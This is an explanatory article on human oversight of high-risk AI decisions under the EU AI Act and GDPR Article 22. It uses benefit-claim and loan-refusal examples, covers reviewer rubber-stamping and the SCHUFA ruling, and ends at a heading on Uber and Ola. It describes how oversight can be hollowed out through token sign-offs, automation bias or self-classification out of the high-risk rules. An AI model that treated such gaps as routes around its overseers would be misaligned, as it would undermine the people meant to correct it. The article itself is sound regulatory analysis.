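# Human review of consequential AI decisions: EU rules, reviewer qualifications and rubber-stamping

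## What is human review of an AI decision, and which decisions must have it?

Human review of an AI decision means that a person examines an AI system's output in an individual case and has the power to change the result. Banks, employers, hospitals, police forces and public agencies use AI systems to score, rank or recommend, and many of these organisations place a member of staff between the system and the people it affects. The European Union's main law on the subject is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. The Act uses the broader term "human oversight", which includes monitoring a running system, interpreting its outputs, overruling them and shutting the system down. The oversight rules for decisions about jobs, credit, benefits, policing and migration are already law but do not apply until 2 December 2027.

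### One claim, from data to appeal

Suppose a warehouse worker loses a job and applies to a public agency for unemployment benefit. The agency's software reads the application form, fetches the worker's employment record from another government database, and works out whether the worker qualifies, for how much and for how long. The record shows ten months of contributions and the rules require twelve, so the software recommends refusal. The record is wrong because a former employer has not yet reported two months' pay. A case handler then opens the claim and sees the recommendation beside the worker's documents, which include payslips for the missing months.

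When the system recommends refusing a benefit, a handler who checks the payslips can override it, which means replacing its output with a different result, and grant the benefit. If the handler confirms the recommendation instead, the applicant receives a refusal and can appeal. Another official or a court then looks at the claim afresh, perhaps months after the money should have arrived.

The provider is the company that developed the software, or had it developed, and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the agency, which uses the software under its own authority. The reviewer is the case handler, whose job is to check. A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agency that turns a general-purpose AI tool into one that recommends refusals may take on the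 provider's obligations as well as its own.

### In the loop, on the loop, and after a complaint

In the example, the case handler must confirm each decision before it reaches the applicant. Engineers call this a human in the loop. The agency could instead let the software issue decisions while a supervisor follows them on a dashboard and stops or changes any that look wrong, which is called a human on the loop. An appeal comes later still and starts only if the applicant objects, so it does not help applicants who don't know the record was wrong or lack the stamina to fight it.

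People use these phrases loosely. "In the loop" can describe an annotator who labels training examples or a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting the roles by whether the process would still produce a decision if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is part of the decision and the role is "constitutive". If it would, but the person can stop or change the result, the role is "corrective".

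A well-known scale of automation from 2000 has two neighbouring steps. In one, a computer acts if a human approves, and in the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux think the human's role changes in kind between these steps, though the difference can look tiny on a process chart. In a busy week at the benefits agency, an approval rule would leave unread claims piling up and applicants waiting, while a veto rule would let unread refusals go out. The same employee can hold both roles. If the agency pays successful claims automatically but requires a signature on refusals, the case handler is a gate for refusals and at most a switch for grants.

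Corrective work also varies in its timing. Baum and Laux distinguish intervention in a live decision from periodic review of logs, which can only improve later decisions, and from limits that people set in advance on what the system may do. A decision is live until it takes effect, however much time has passed, so a supervisor who checks a day's batch of refusals before the agency posts them is still intervening in live decisions. An appeal fits none of these categories well because it changes one person's decision, but only after the refusal has taken effect.

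The same paper makes a more contentious claim about the AI Act. Baum and Laux treat human oversight as corrective, and add that the overseer must be systematically prepared for the task and able to intervene in a way that substantially reduces the risks from the AI. On this view, a case handler who must click "approve" on every refusal, and does so without thinking, takes part in the decision but does not oversee the AI. The reviewer and the overseer may well be the same person, however, and someone who has to keep claims moving is badly placed to stand back from the system. Baum and Laux suggest having another employee look for patterns across many cases, and building software that shows where the handler's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They report no test of either remedy. They also do not set out to interpret the Act's own terms, so a court may draw the line elsewhere.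 Still, the gate-or-switch question is a quick way to find out what a promise of "human involvement" means in practice.

### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems rather than of a general list of decisions. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign people to do it. Oversight does not necessarily mean that someone looks at every case. Whether a decision must have it depends on whether the system involved is high-risk, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

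One route is through product safety law. It covers an AI system that is itself a product under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, if the product must pass an assessment by an independent body. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives medical devices and toys as examples, so this route will often cover AI that supports a diagnosis. The European Union's July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that only adds convenience, improves performance or checks quality for reasons unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

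The other route is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, and most decisions about people's rights enter through it. The unemployment claim falls under essential services, which includes systems that public authorities, or contractors acting for them, use to assess eligibility for benefits and healthcare or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This area also covers credit scoring; risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance; and sorting emergency calls and patients.

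The European Commission treats systems that flag benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk because a flag can delay or stop a payment. The Act's credit entry, however, excludes systems that mainly detect financial fraud. This heading also excludes car insurance and, on the Commission's reading, systems for holiday loans and systems insurers use to check whether a health-insurance claim is valid.

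Other parts of Annex III cover these uses:

- **Work and education:** recruiting and managing workers, deciding admission to schools and universities, evaluating what students have learned, and detecting prohibited behaviour by students.
- **Policing:** assessing the risk that a person will offend, reoffend or become a victim of crime, judging the reliability of evidence, polygraphs, and profiling during investigations.
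- **Migration:** assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter or stay, and helping officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications.
- **Courts and elections:** assisting judges, and influencing how people vote.
- **Biometrics:** identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive characteristics, and recognising emotions.
- **Infrastructure:** safety in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

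A use on the list can still be unlawful. Emotion recognition is listed, for instance, but the Act bans it at work except for medical or safety reasons.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the terms of service rule out high-risk uses but the advertising promotes them, the European Commission would still classify the system as high-risk. It would also classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider presents it as good for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

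### The exemptions, and why adding a reviewer is not one

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk category even though its use appears in Annex III. The system has to meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing documents into fixed categories or spotting duplicates;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
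- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the finished human assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or searching.

The idea behind all of them is that the system does not materially influence the outcome. The European Commission reads them narrowly. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" involves a value judgement, so a tool that does this is not performing a merely procedural task. A tool that "improves" a finished decision by proposing a substantially different one does not qualify either. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules. If their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the Commission assesses them as one system. It applies the same rule to AI agents that work together.

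Its examples from benefits offices show where the line falls.

| Tool | Status in the draft guidelines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit, for how long and how much | High-risk | It evaluates the person's eligibility |
| Flags sickness-benefit claims for a case handler to investigate | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |
| Chatbot that answers a handler's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk | The answers materially influence the decision |
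| Chatbot that supplies facts, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | It does not evaluate the facts |
| Summarises medical reports | Exempt | The handler must still review the relevant information in the reports |
| Translates applications | Exempt | Translation is necessary but does not decide eligibility |
| Indicates which office should assess a claim | Outside Annex III | It does not evaluate eligibility |

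The entry on medical summaries is the least certain because it depends on the handler reading the reports themselves. If a summary leaves out a diagnosis and the handler reads only the summary, the tool has shaped the outcome just as a recommendation would. This is a realistic worry because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output.

The European Commission says a provider cannot exempt a system from the high-risk rules "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because adding a reviewer does not change what the system is for. The provider of the refusal system therefore could not rely on the case handler who signs off each claim. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task really is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. This reading seems right, because human oversight is itself one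 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If a signature were enough to leave the category, any provider could add a confirmation button and avoid the other requirements.

The exemptions do not apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Predicting which claimants are likely to commit fraud is profiling, but grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling. The rule also applies when the people profiled are staff. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from an employer's past hiring decisions, which could qualify it for an exemption, but it stays high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

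Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Neither the provider nor the deployer of an exempt system has to meet the Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight, so a wrong self-assessment can leave applicants without that protection until someone finds the error.

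This interpretation is provisional because the European Commission published the guidelines as a draft, on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. When it does, it will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities are still likely to start from it. The exemptions are more certain because they are in the Act itself, and the July amendment did not change Article 6(3).

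### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for product-related systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties were due to start. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's research note on the timetable, *AI Act* (2025), reports that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

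If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The preamble to the European Union's regulation extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model, provided the first unit was on the market before that date. If a provider sells a credit-scoring system to one bank in November 2027 and an identical one to another bank in 2029, the high-risk duties apply to neither, and the exemption has no end date unless the design changes significantly. That gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027 and to be cautious about redesigns afterwards.

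Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. AI components that were in place in certain large EU databases before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030. The European Commission's draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for other existing systems, but the July regulation replaced that date.

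For the benefits agency, the date the oversight requirements apply depends on when it began using its software. A new Annex III system introduced in 2028 must meet them from the start. A system already running in November 2027 can keep recommending refusals without meeting them until August 2030, provided its design does not change significantly. Until then, the applicant must rely on other law, including the right of appeal and the limits that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already places on solely automated decisions.

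## What does the EU AI Act require of providers and deployers?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it for human oversight and identify the measures this requires. The deployer must choose the people who oversee the system and carry out those measures. These duties do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, so nobody has enforced them yet and several key terms remain untested.

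A bank is a good example because credit scoring is on the Annex III list and a bank owes almost every duty that bears on review. Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applications and recommends approval or refusal. The system recommends refusing a freelance translator's application because the translator's account shows two months without income. The translator's clients had paid late, and the invoices in the file prove it. A credit officer has the recommendation on screen and can open the file.

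### What the provider must build

Article 14 first requires that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively" for as long as they are in use, with the help of suitable interface tools, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments. Article 16, which the legal reference site Eduverse reproduces in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes the provider responsible for all the design requirements in this part of the Act. The Act does not define "effectively", but few people would call oversight effective if the credit officer's screen had a score, an "accept" button and no link to the invoices.

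The second paragraph sets the aim of human oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers normal use and foreseeable misuse, with particular emphasis on risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. This aim is narrower than preventing all bad lending decisions. A scoring system that is slightly too generous may cost the bank money without threatening anyone's rights, while one that marks down applicants from a particular ethnic group threatens their right not to be discriminated against.

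Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The third paragraph allows two kinds of measure. The provider can build a measure into the software, for example by making the officer open the supporting documents before confirming a refusal. It can also specify a measure for the deployer, such as a second reading of every refusal above a certain sum. In both cases the provider identifies the measure before the sale. The wording lets the provider use either kind alone, so it could rely mostly on the bank's procedures, but it would still have to supply an interface that makes them workable.

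### Five abilities, at a credit officer's desk

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies each ability to the loan example.

| Article 14(4) | The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for the credit officer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that scores are less reliable for people with irregular income, and noticing if refusals of freelancers suddenly double |
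| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Knowing how easy it is to stop reading once the screen shows "refuse" |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 30 means a 30% chance of default or a place in the bottom third of applicants |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Granting the translator's loan in spite of the recommendation, or assessing the file by hand |
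| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it safely | Halting the scoring so that waiting applications go to staff and do not turn into automatic refusals |

The power to override is the strongest of these abilities, since it must exist "in any particular situation". The clause on automation bias is much weaker. It requires the provider to enable officers to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, but a person can be fully aware of a bias and still act on it. A lenient authority might also accept a warning on the login screen as enough to meet this requirement.

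Few banks would want a junior branch officer to be able to use the stop control to halt lending across the country. But Article 14 refers to overseers in the plural and does not require one person to have all five abilities. A bank could plausibly let the officer override individual recommendations and give the stop control to a risk manager, provided the officer can reach that manager quickly. This arrangement is weakest on the first ability, because an officer who sees forty files a day may not notice a pattern that is obvious in the monthly totals, and the manager may see those totals without ever opening a file.

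### Two people for a biometric match

The fifth paragraph has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. If a stadium operator uses such a system to look for banned supporters, where other law permits it, the operator may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

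The Act's preamble explains that two people must check a match separately because an incorrect match can have serious consequences. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, the two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. The rule should not cause unnecessary delay, and it could be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. The recital does not explain what "separately" means. If the second person sees "confirmed by colleague" before comparing the faces, the checks are hardly independent, but the log could look the same as if they were.

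EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. Without such a waiver, police will need both people. The exception covers the fields in which a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

A minimum safeguard still applies when police use "post-remote" identification, which means searching recorded material after the event. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of such a search. They also need authorisation, no later than 48 hours after the search, from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. The authorisation rule does not apply to the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable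 facts. The Act does not settle whether one officer's glance at the match is enough to stop a decision being based "solely" on the output, or whether police need other evidence.

### What the reviewer has to go on

A credit officer who can overrule an AI system also needs to know when to do so. Three neighbouring articles require the provider to supply much of that knowledge, and Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces them in full.

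Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider identifies and estimates known and foreseeable risks, adds what it learns once customers are using the system, and acts on the results. It must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then controls the risks it cannot eliminate and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. In choosing these measures, it must consider the knowledge and experience it can expect the deployer to have. The provider of the loan system should discover before the sale that late payments make freelancers look poorer than they are. It could then change how the system calculates income or, if that is impossible, warn the bank and show the officer the invoices.

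Under the same article, the provider must test the system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. The tests must ensure that the system meets all the requirements in this part of the Act, including human oversight. Read literally, this means the provider must test whether people can oversee the system as well as whether its predictions are accurate. Article 9 does not prescribe a method, and choosing one is difficult. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a trade-off between checklists, which are simple but potentially ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in such varied settings. A checklist can confirm that the loan system has an override button, but a trial with loan officers is needed to find out whether they would press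 it in the translator's case.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. The logs must help people to identify risks, to follow the system's performance after the sale and to monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification the Act prescribes minimum contents:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input that produced a match;
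- the identity of the people who verified the result.

No equivalent list exists for credit, benefits or recruitment. A provider could argue that its loan system complies even if the logs do not show which officer handled a refusal, how long they spent on it or whether they opened the file. An authority could reply that these events are relevant to monitoring. Until somebody settles the point, a bank that wants to know how its reviewers behave should require those fields in the purchase contract.

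Under Article 13, the provider must give the deployer complete, clear and comprehensible instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups, so the bank might learn that the system performs worse on freelancers. The provider must include information on how to explain and interpret outputs only "where applicable". The instructions go to the bank as an organisation, so the provider may have met its obligation even if the compliance department files them and the credit officer works without ever seeing them.

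Sometimes the provider does not have the information to pass on. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with software and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions that a provider can answer with evidence. Their test case was a recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist, while recruiters make the final choice. They found that the provider can struggle to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer. As a result, the employer may have trouble overseeing the system meaningfully, and the applicants bear the consequences.

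As a partial remedy, Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs in order to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. An opaque model remains hard to interpret even when a contract gives the provider documents and access.

### What the deployer must do

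Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The bank must also take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff follow the provider's instructions, which might include having an officer read the supporting documents before any refusal. It can still organise its own staff and resources, so it can decide whether branch officers or a central team read the documents.

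To the extent that the bank controls the system's input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty could prevent the translator's problem at the source, because with better data a reviewer would not have to correct the same error every day.

The bank must also monitor the system. If it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. These duties apply even without proof of the risk. Suppose officers overrule forty refusals in a month because the applicants were freelancers whose clients had paid them late. Reporting the problem and suspending the system would also protect applicants whose officers did not check the refusals. The bank therefore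 needs someone to collect the overrides and read the reasons for them. After a serious incident, the bank must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

A financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules that already bind it under EU financial services law. It must still assign competent reviewers, so a bank cannot rely on its existing risk committee instead.

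Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period, and financial institutions keep the logs with their regulatory records. Many disputes last longer than six months. A job applicant who challenges a rejection after eight months may find that the employer has already deleted the record of what the system recommended. The applicant could argue that a longer period was "appropriate", but the Act sets no figure beyond the six-month minimum.

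Article 26 also requires deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or help make them, to tell those people that they are subject to the system. The bank would have to tell the translator that it uses a scoring system. Article 26 does not require it to say whether an officer read the file, although the translator may have a separate right to an explanation under Article 86. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

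Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system, and they may not use one that is missing from the EU database.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also put their plans in writing before they first use the system. Article 27 requires them to assess how its use may affect fundamental rights. The duty covers Annex III systems except those for infrastructure, and three groups of deployers owe it:

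- bodies governed by public law, such as the benefits agency;
- private organisations that provide public services, which the European Commission's *Recital 96* page links to areas such as education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice;
- any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

The bank is in the third group. An ordinary private company that uses AI to sort job applications is in none of the groups, even though a wrong rejection can deprive someone of a livelihood. The company still has to assign reviewers and monitor the system, but it does not have to send anyone an assessment under Article 27.

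The assessment must describe the process in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also describe how the deployer will implement human oversight according to the provider's instructions, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms. Because the Act requires only a description of oversight, a bank could write that "a trained officer reviews each refusal" without giving the number of refusals per officer or any evidence that officers notice wrong ones. The deployer must update the assessment when it considers that something in it has changed, and a sharp rise in the officers' caseload ought to count as such a change.

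A deployer may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, or on one carried out by the provider. Since the July amendment, it may also refer to, or copy from, the relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, a similar exercise under the GDPR. This saves work but makes it easier to submit a file without fresh thought. A provider's assessment is also unlikely to describe the workload of a particular bank's officers.

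The deployer sends the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority on an official template, which is still a draft. A European Commission notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, opened a consultation that runs until 15 January 2027. The Commission's AI Office wrote the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template's questions follow the order of Article 27, and a draft explanatory notice covers matters such as who must carry out an assessment and when. The AI Office also invited deployers to try the template on one of their own systems, with applications due by 4 December. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online version will follow.

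Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public-sector deployers, so national authorities have discretion to scrutinise a system's effect on rights more rigorously before a public body uses it. The provider's duties, however, are fully harmonised across the EU. If this is right, a country that doubts a benefits agency's review process has more room to act against the agency's plans than to demand a different design from the software company.

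### Fines and enforcement

Article 99, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, sets the maximum fine for a provider that breaches Article 16 or a deployer that breaches Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the lower amount applies, so a software company with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same rule for smaller companies.

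Authorities must consider how many people were affected, the damage, whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and the technical and organisational measures the company had in place. A bank with good records of how its officers handled refusals would be in a better position than one with only a policy document.

The Act's system of fines has two gaps. Article 27, which requires the impact assessment, is not among the provisions that carry the €15 million or 3% maximum. Member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so they can still punish a deployer that skips the assessment, but they choose the level. They also decide how far authorities may fine public bodies, so one country could fine a benefits agency whose case handlers merely click "approve", while another could exempt its agency altogether. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions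 up to €750,000 for breaches of this kind.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. Under *Article 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the EU's general regulation on product checks applies to AI systems, and that regulation's rules for businesses also cover deployers. The AI Office takes over in two cases: when one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, and when an AI system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the person complaining to a new decision in their case.

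### Must a person check every decision?

These duties do not specify how many decisions a person has to look at. Suppose the bank receives 20,000 applications a month and its officers examine only the 1,000 that the system marks as borderline. The translator's score is far below the borderline range, so the refusal goes out without being read by any of the officers who had the power to overrule it.

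On the narrow reading, the bank may have complied. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of penalties for failed oversight, states that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system but does not require one to be present. Baum and Laux reach a similar position by distinguishing gates from switches, since an overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision.

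Much of the wording supports the view that the Act does not require a person to review every decision. Article 14 requires that overseers "are enabled" to act, and the preamble refers to decisions about "if, when and how to intervene", which implies that they will sometimes not intervene. Article 26 covers systems that "make decisions" as well as those that assist with them. The legislators barred anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification result until two people have confirmed it, but they did not write the same rule for credit or benefits.

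A stricter reading starts from the word "effectively" and the aim of minimising risks to fundamental rights. A dashboard that can show a system refusing too many freelancers will not show that one translator's clients paid late. When the harm comes from individual mistakes and the evidence of them is in the file, supervisors who never open the file can do little to prevent it. Proportionality also supports this reading, because a wrong refusal of a subsistence benefit calls for closer oversight than a wrong refusal of a small loan. The bank would at least have to show that its 1,000 borderline cases include most of the refusals likely to be wrong. If it could not, it would have to check more of them, perhaps all.

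The narrow reading fits the text better as a general rule, but the provider's instructions can still create a duty to check each case. If the provider decides that the risk calls for an officer to examine every refusal and writes this into the instructions, Article 26 requires the bank to do it. The bank's duty therefore depends heavily on what the provider chooses before the sale, and the provider has a commercial reason to require little review, since customers buy such systems partly to save staff time. The authority can challenge a choice that leaves oversight ineffective, but it would need some way to measure effectiveness.

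A mandatory signature might not satisfy those who favour the stricter reading either, since an officer can sign without reviewing the decision. Baum and Laux think supervision from outside the decision can protect people better than a signature given without review. This is plausible for faults that show up as patterns, but less so for the translator's invoices.

Official guidance has not yet settled this. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted at the time, in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, that guidance on the obligations themselves would follow. A harmonised standard on oversight, now in draft, could give providers a firmer basis for design. If the bank lets the system refuse the translator with no human involvement, it might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of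 the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions.

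## When does human involvement count in law, and how can a decision be contested?

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, human involvement counts only if the person can change the decision and genuinely considers whether to do so. If nobody does both, the decision is considered solely automated and is prohibited unless one of three exceptions applies. Article 22 has applied since May 2018, so a freelance translator who was refused a bank loan can rely on it before the AI Act's oversight duties begin.

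### The prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, that it is a prohibition in principle. A company can therefore breach it even if nobody invokes it.

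A solely automated decision is lawful only if it:

- is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- has the authorisation of EU or national law that also protects the person's rights;
- rests on the person's explicit consent.

The contract exception applies only if automation is "necessary". In joint guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said it is not necessary if the organisation could reach the same goal by effective but less intrusive means. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software for a first sift. A bank branch with forty loan applications a day would find it harder to argue that it needs automation. Consent is also a weak basis if the translator can only get a loan by giving it.

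Public bodies will mostly depend on the second exception, which covers decisions authorised by law. A parliament can allow a benefits agency to refuse claims automatically, but the law must include safeguards. Under the other two exceptions, Article 22 gives people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It does not list these rights for decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU has held that the safeguards in such a law must include at least the same three. If software refuses a worker's unemployment claim under a statute, the worker can therefore ask for a person to look at it.

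An organisation can thus involve people before the decision, which takes the decision outside Article 22, or afterwards, as a safeguard for an automated decision that an exception allows. The first arrangement costs much more, because the bank needs a genuine review of every application rather than only those whose applicants ask for one. Many applicants with a good case never ask.

The GDPR does not cover police work on criminal offences, which has its own directive. The Dutch data protection authority's consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) interprets a "solely" automated decision under both laws as one made without meaningful human intervention.

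### What regulators expect of the reviewer

The 2018 guidelines also contain the test that most regulators still use. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A "token gesture" does not count as human involvement, and neither does routinely applying automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result. The authorities expect the organisation to record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

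A credit officer could fail any part of this test. The officer may lack authority if they need a manager's permission to grant a loan against the recommendation, and may lack competence if they do not know what the score measures. Organisations can settle authority and competence in advance through job descriptions and training, but the requirement to consider relevant data is the hardest to meet in a busy office because it depends on what the officer does with each file.

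The Dutch authority developed this last requirement in guidance published on 23 July 2025. The guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. If the bank's software calculates the translator's income from account transactions, an officer who checks the transactions again will reach the same figure, but the late-paid invoices, which the software did not use, could change the decision.

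The meaning of "actual influence" is less clear when a reviewer reads every file carefully and almost always agrees with the system. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) argues that reviewers should depart from the system often enough to prove that they can. Hennis writes for a training company, and neither the GDPR nor the 2018 guidelines set such a quota. A careful reviewer of a very accurate system would have little to overrule. The bank should still worry if 5,000 approvals pass without an override, but it would need to know how many of those outputs were wrong before drawing a conclusion.

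### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells banks and other businesses scores predicting whether people will pay their debts. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman the court papers call OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

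OQ complained to the data protection authority of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected the complaint, OQ appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The ruling was the Court's first on Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023).

The CJEU set three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly, so the term can include calculating a creditworthiness score. The second condition was easily met because software produced the score by profiling. For the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A score on which a lender "draws strongly" therefore affects the applicant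 significantly, and producing it is itself an automated decision.

This reasoning places the decision before any bank employee has seen the application. The Court was worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, with OQ entitled to an explanation but unable to get one. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have the information.

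As a result, SCHUFA's scoring was prohibited unless an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German provision that might have authorised it, because the provision regulated the use of scores and did not mention their production. The CJEU left the German court to assess the provision, but added that national law cannot authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy and the need for a lawful basis.

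The Court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. "Almost all cases" is clearly enough, but a bank that grants loans to a third of its low scorers could argue that the score did not determine the outcome. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies beyond outside scoring agencies. A bank that produces its own score holds the information and makes the final decision, so the gap that concerned the Court does not arise. The question is then whether the credit officer's involvement is meaningful.

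Hennis argues that the duty under Article 22 belongs to the organisation that makes the decision about the person, regardless of who built the software. This is a good warning to banks that expect a vendor's compliance documents to protect them. But Hennis's account is incomplete after SCHUFA, because a company that only supplies a score can also be making a decision.

### Uber and Ola: reviewers on paper

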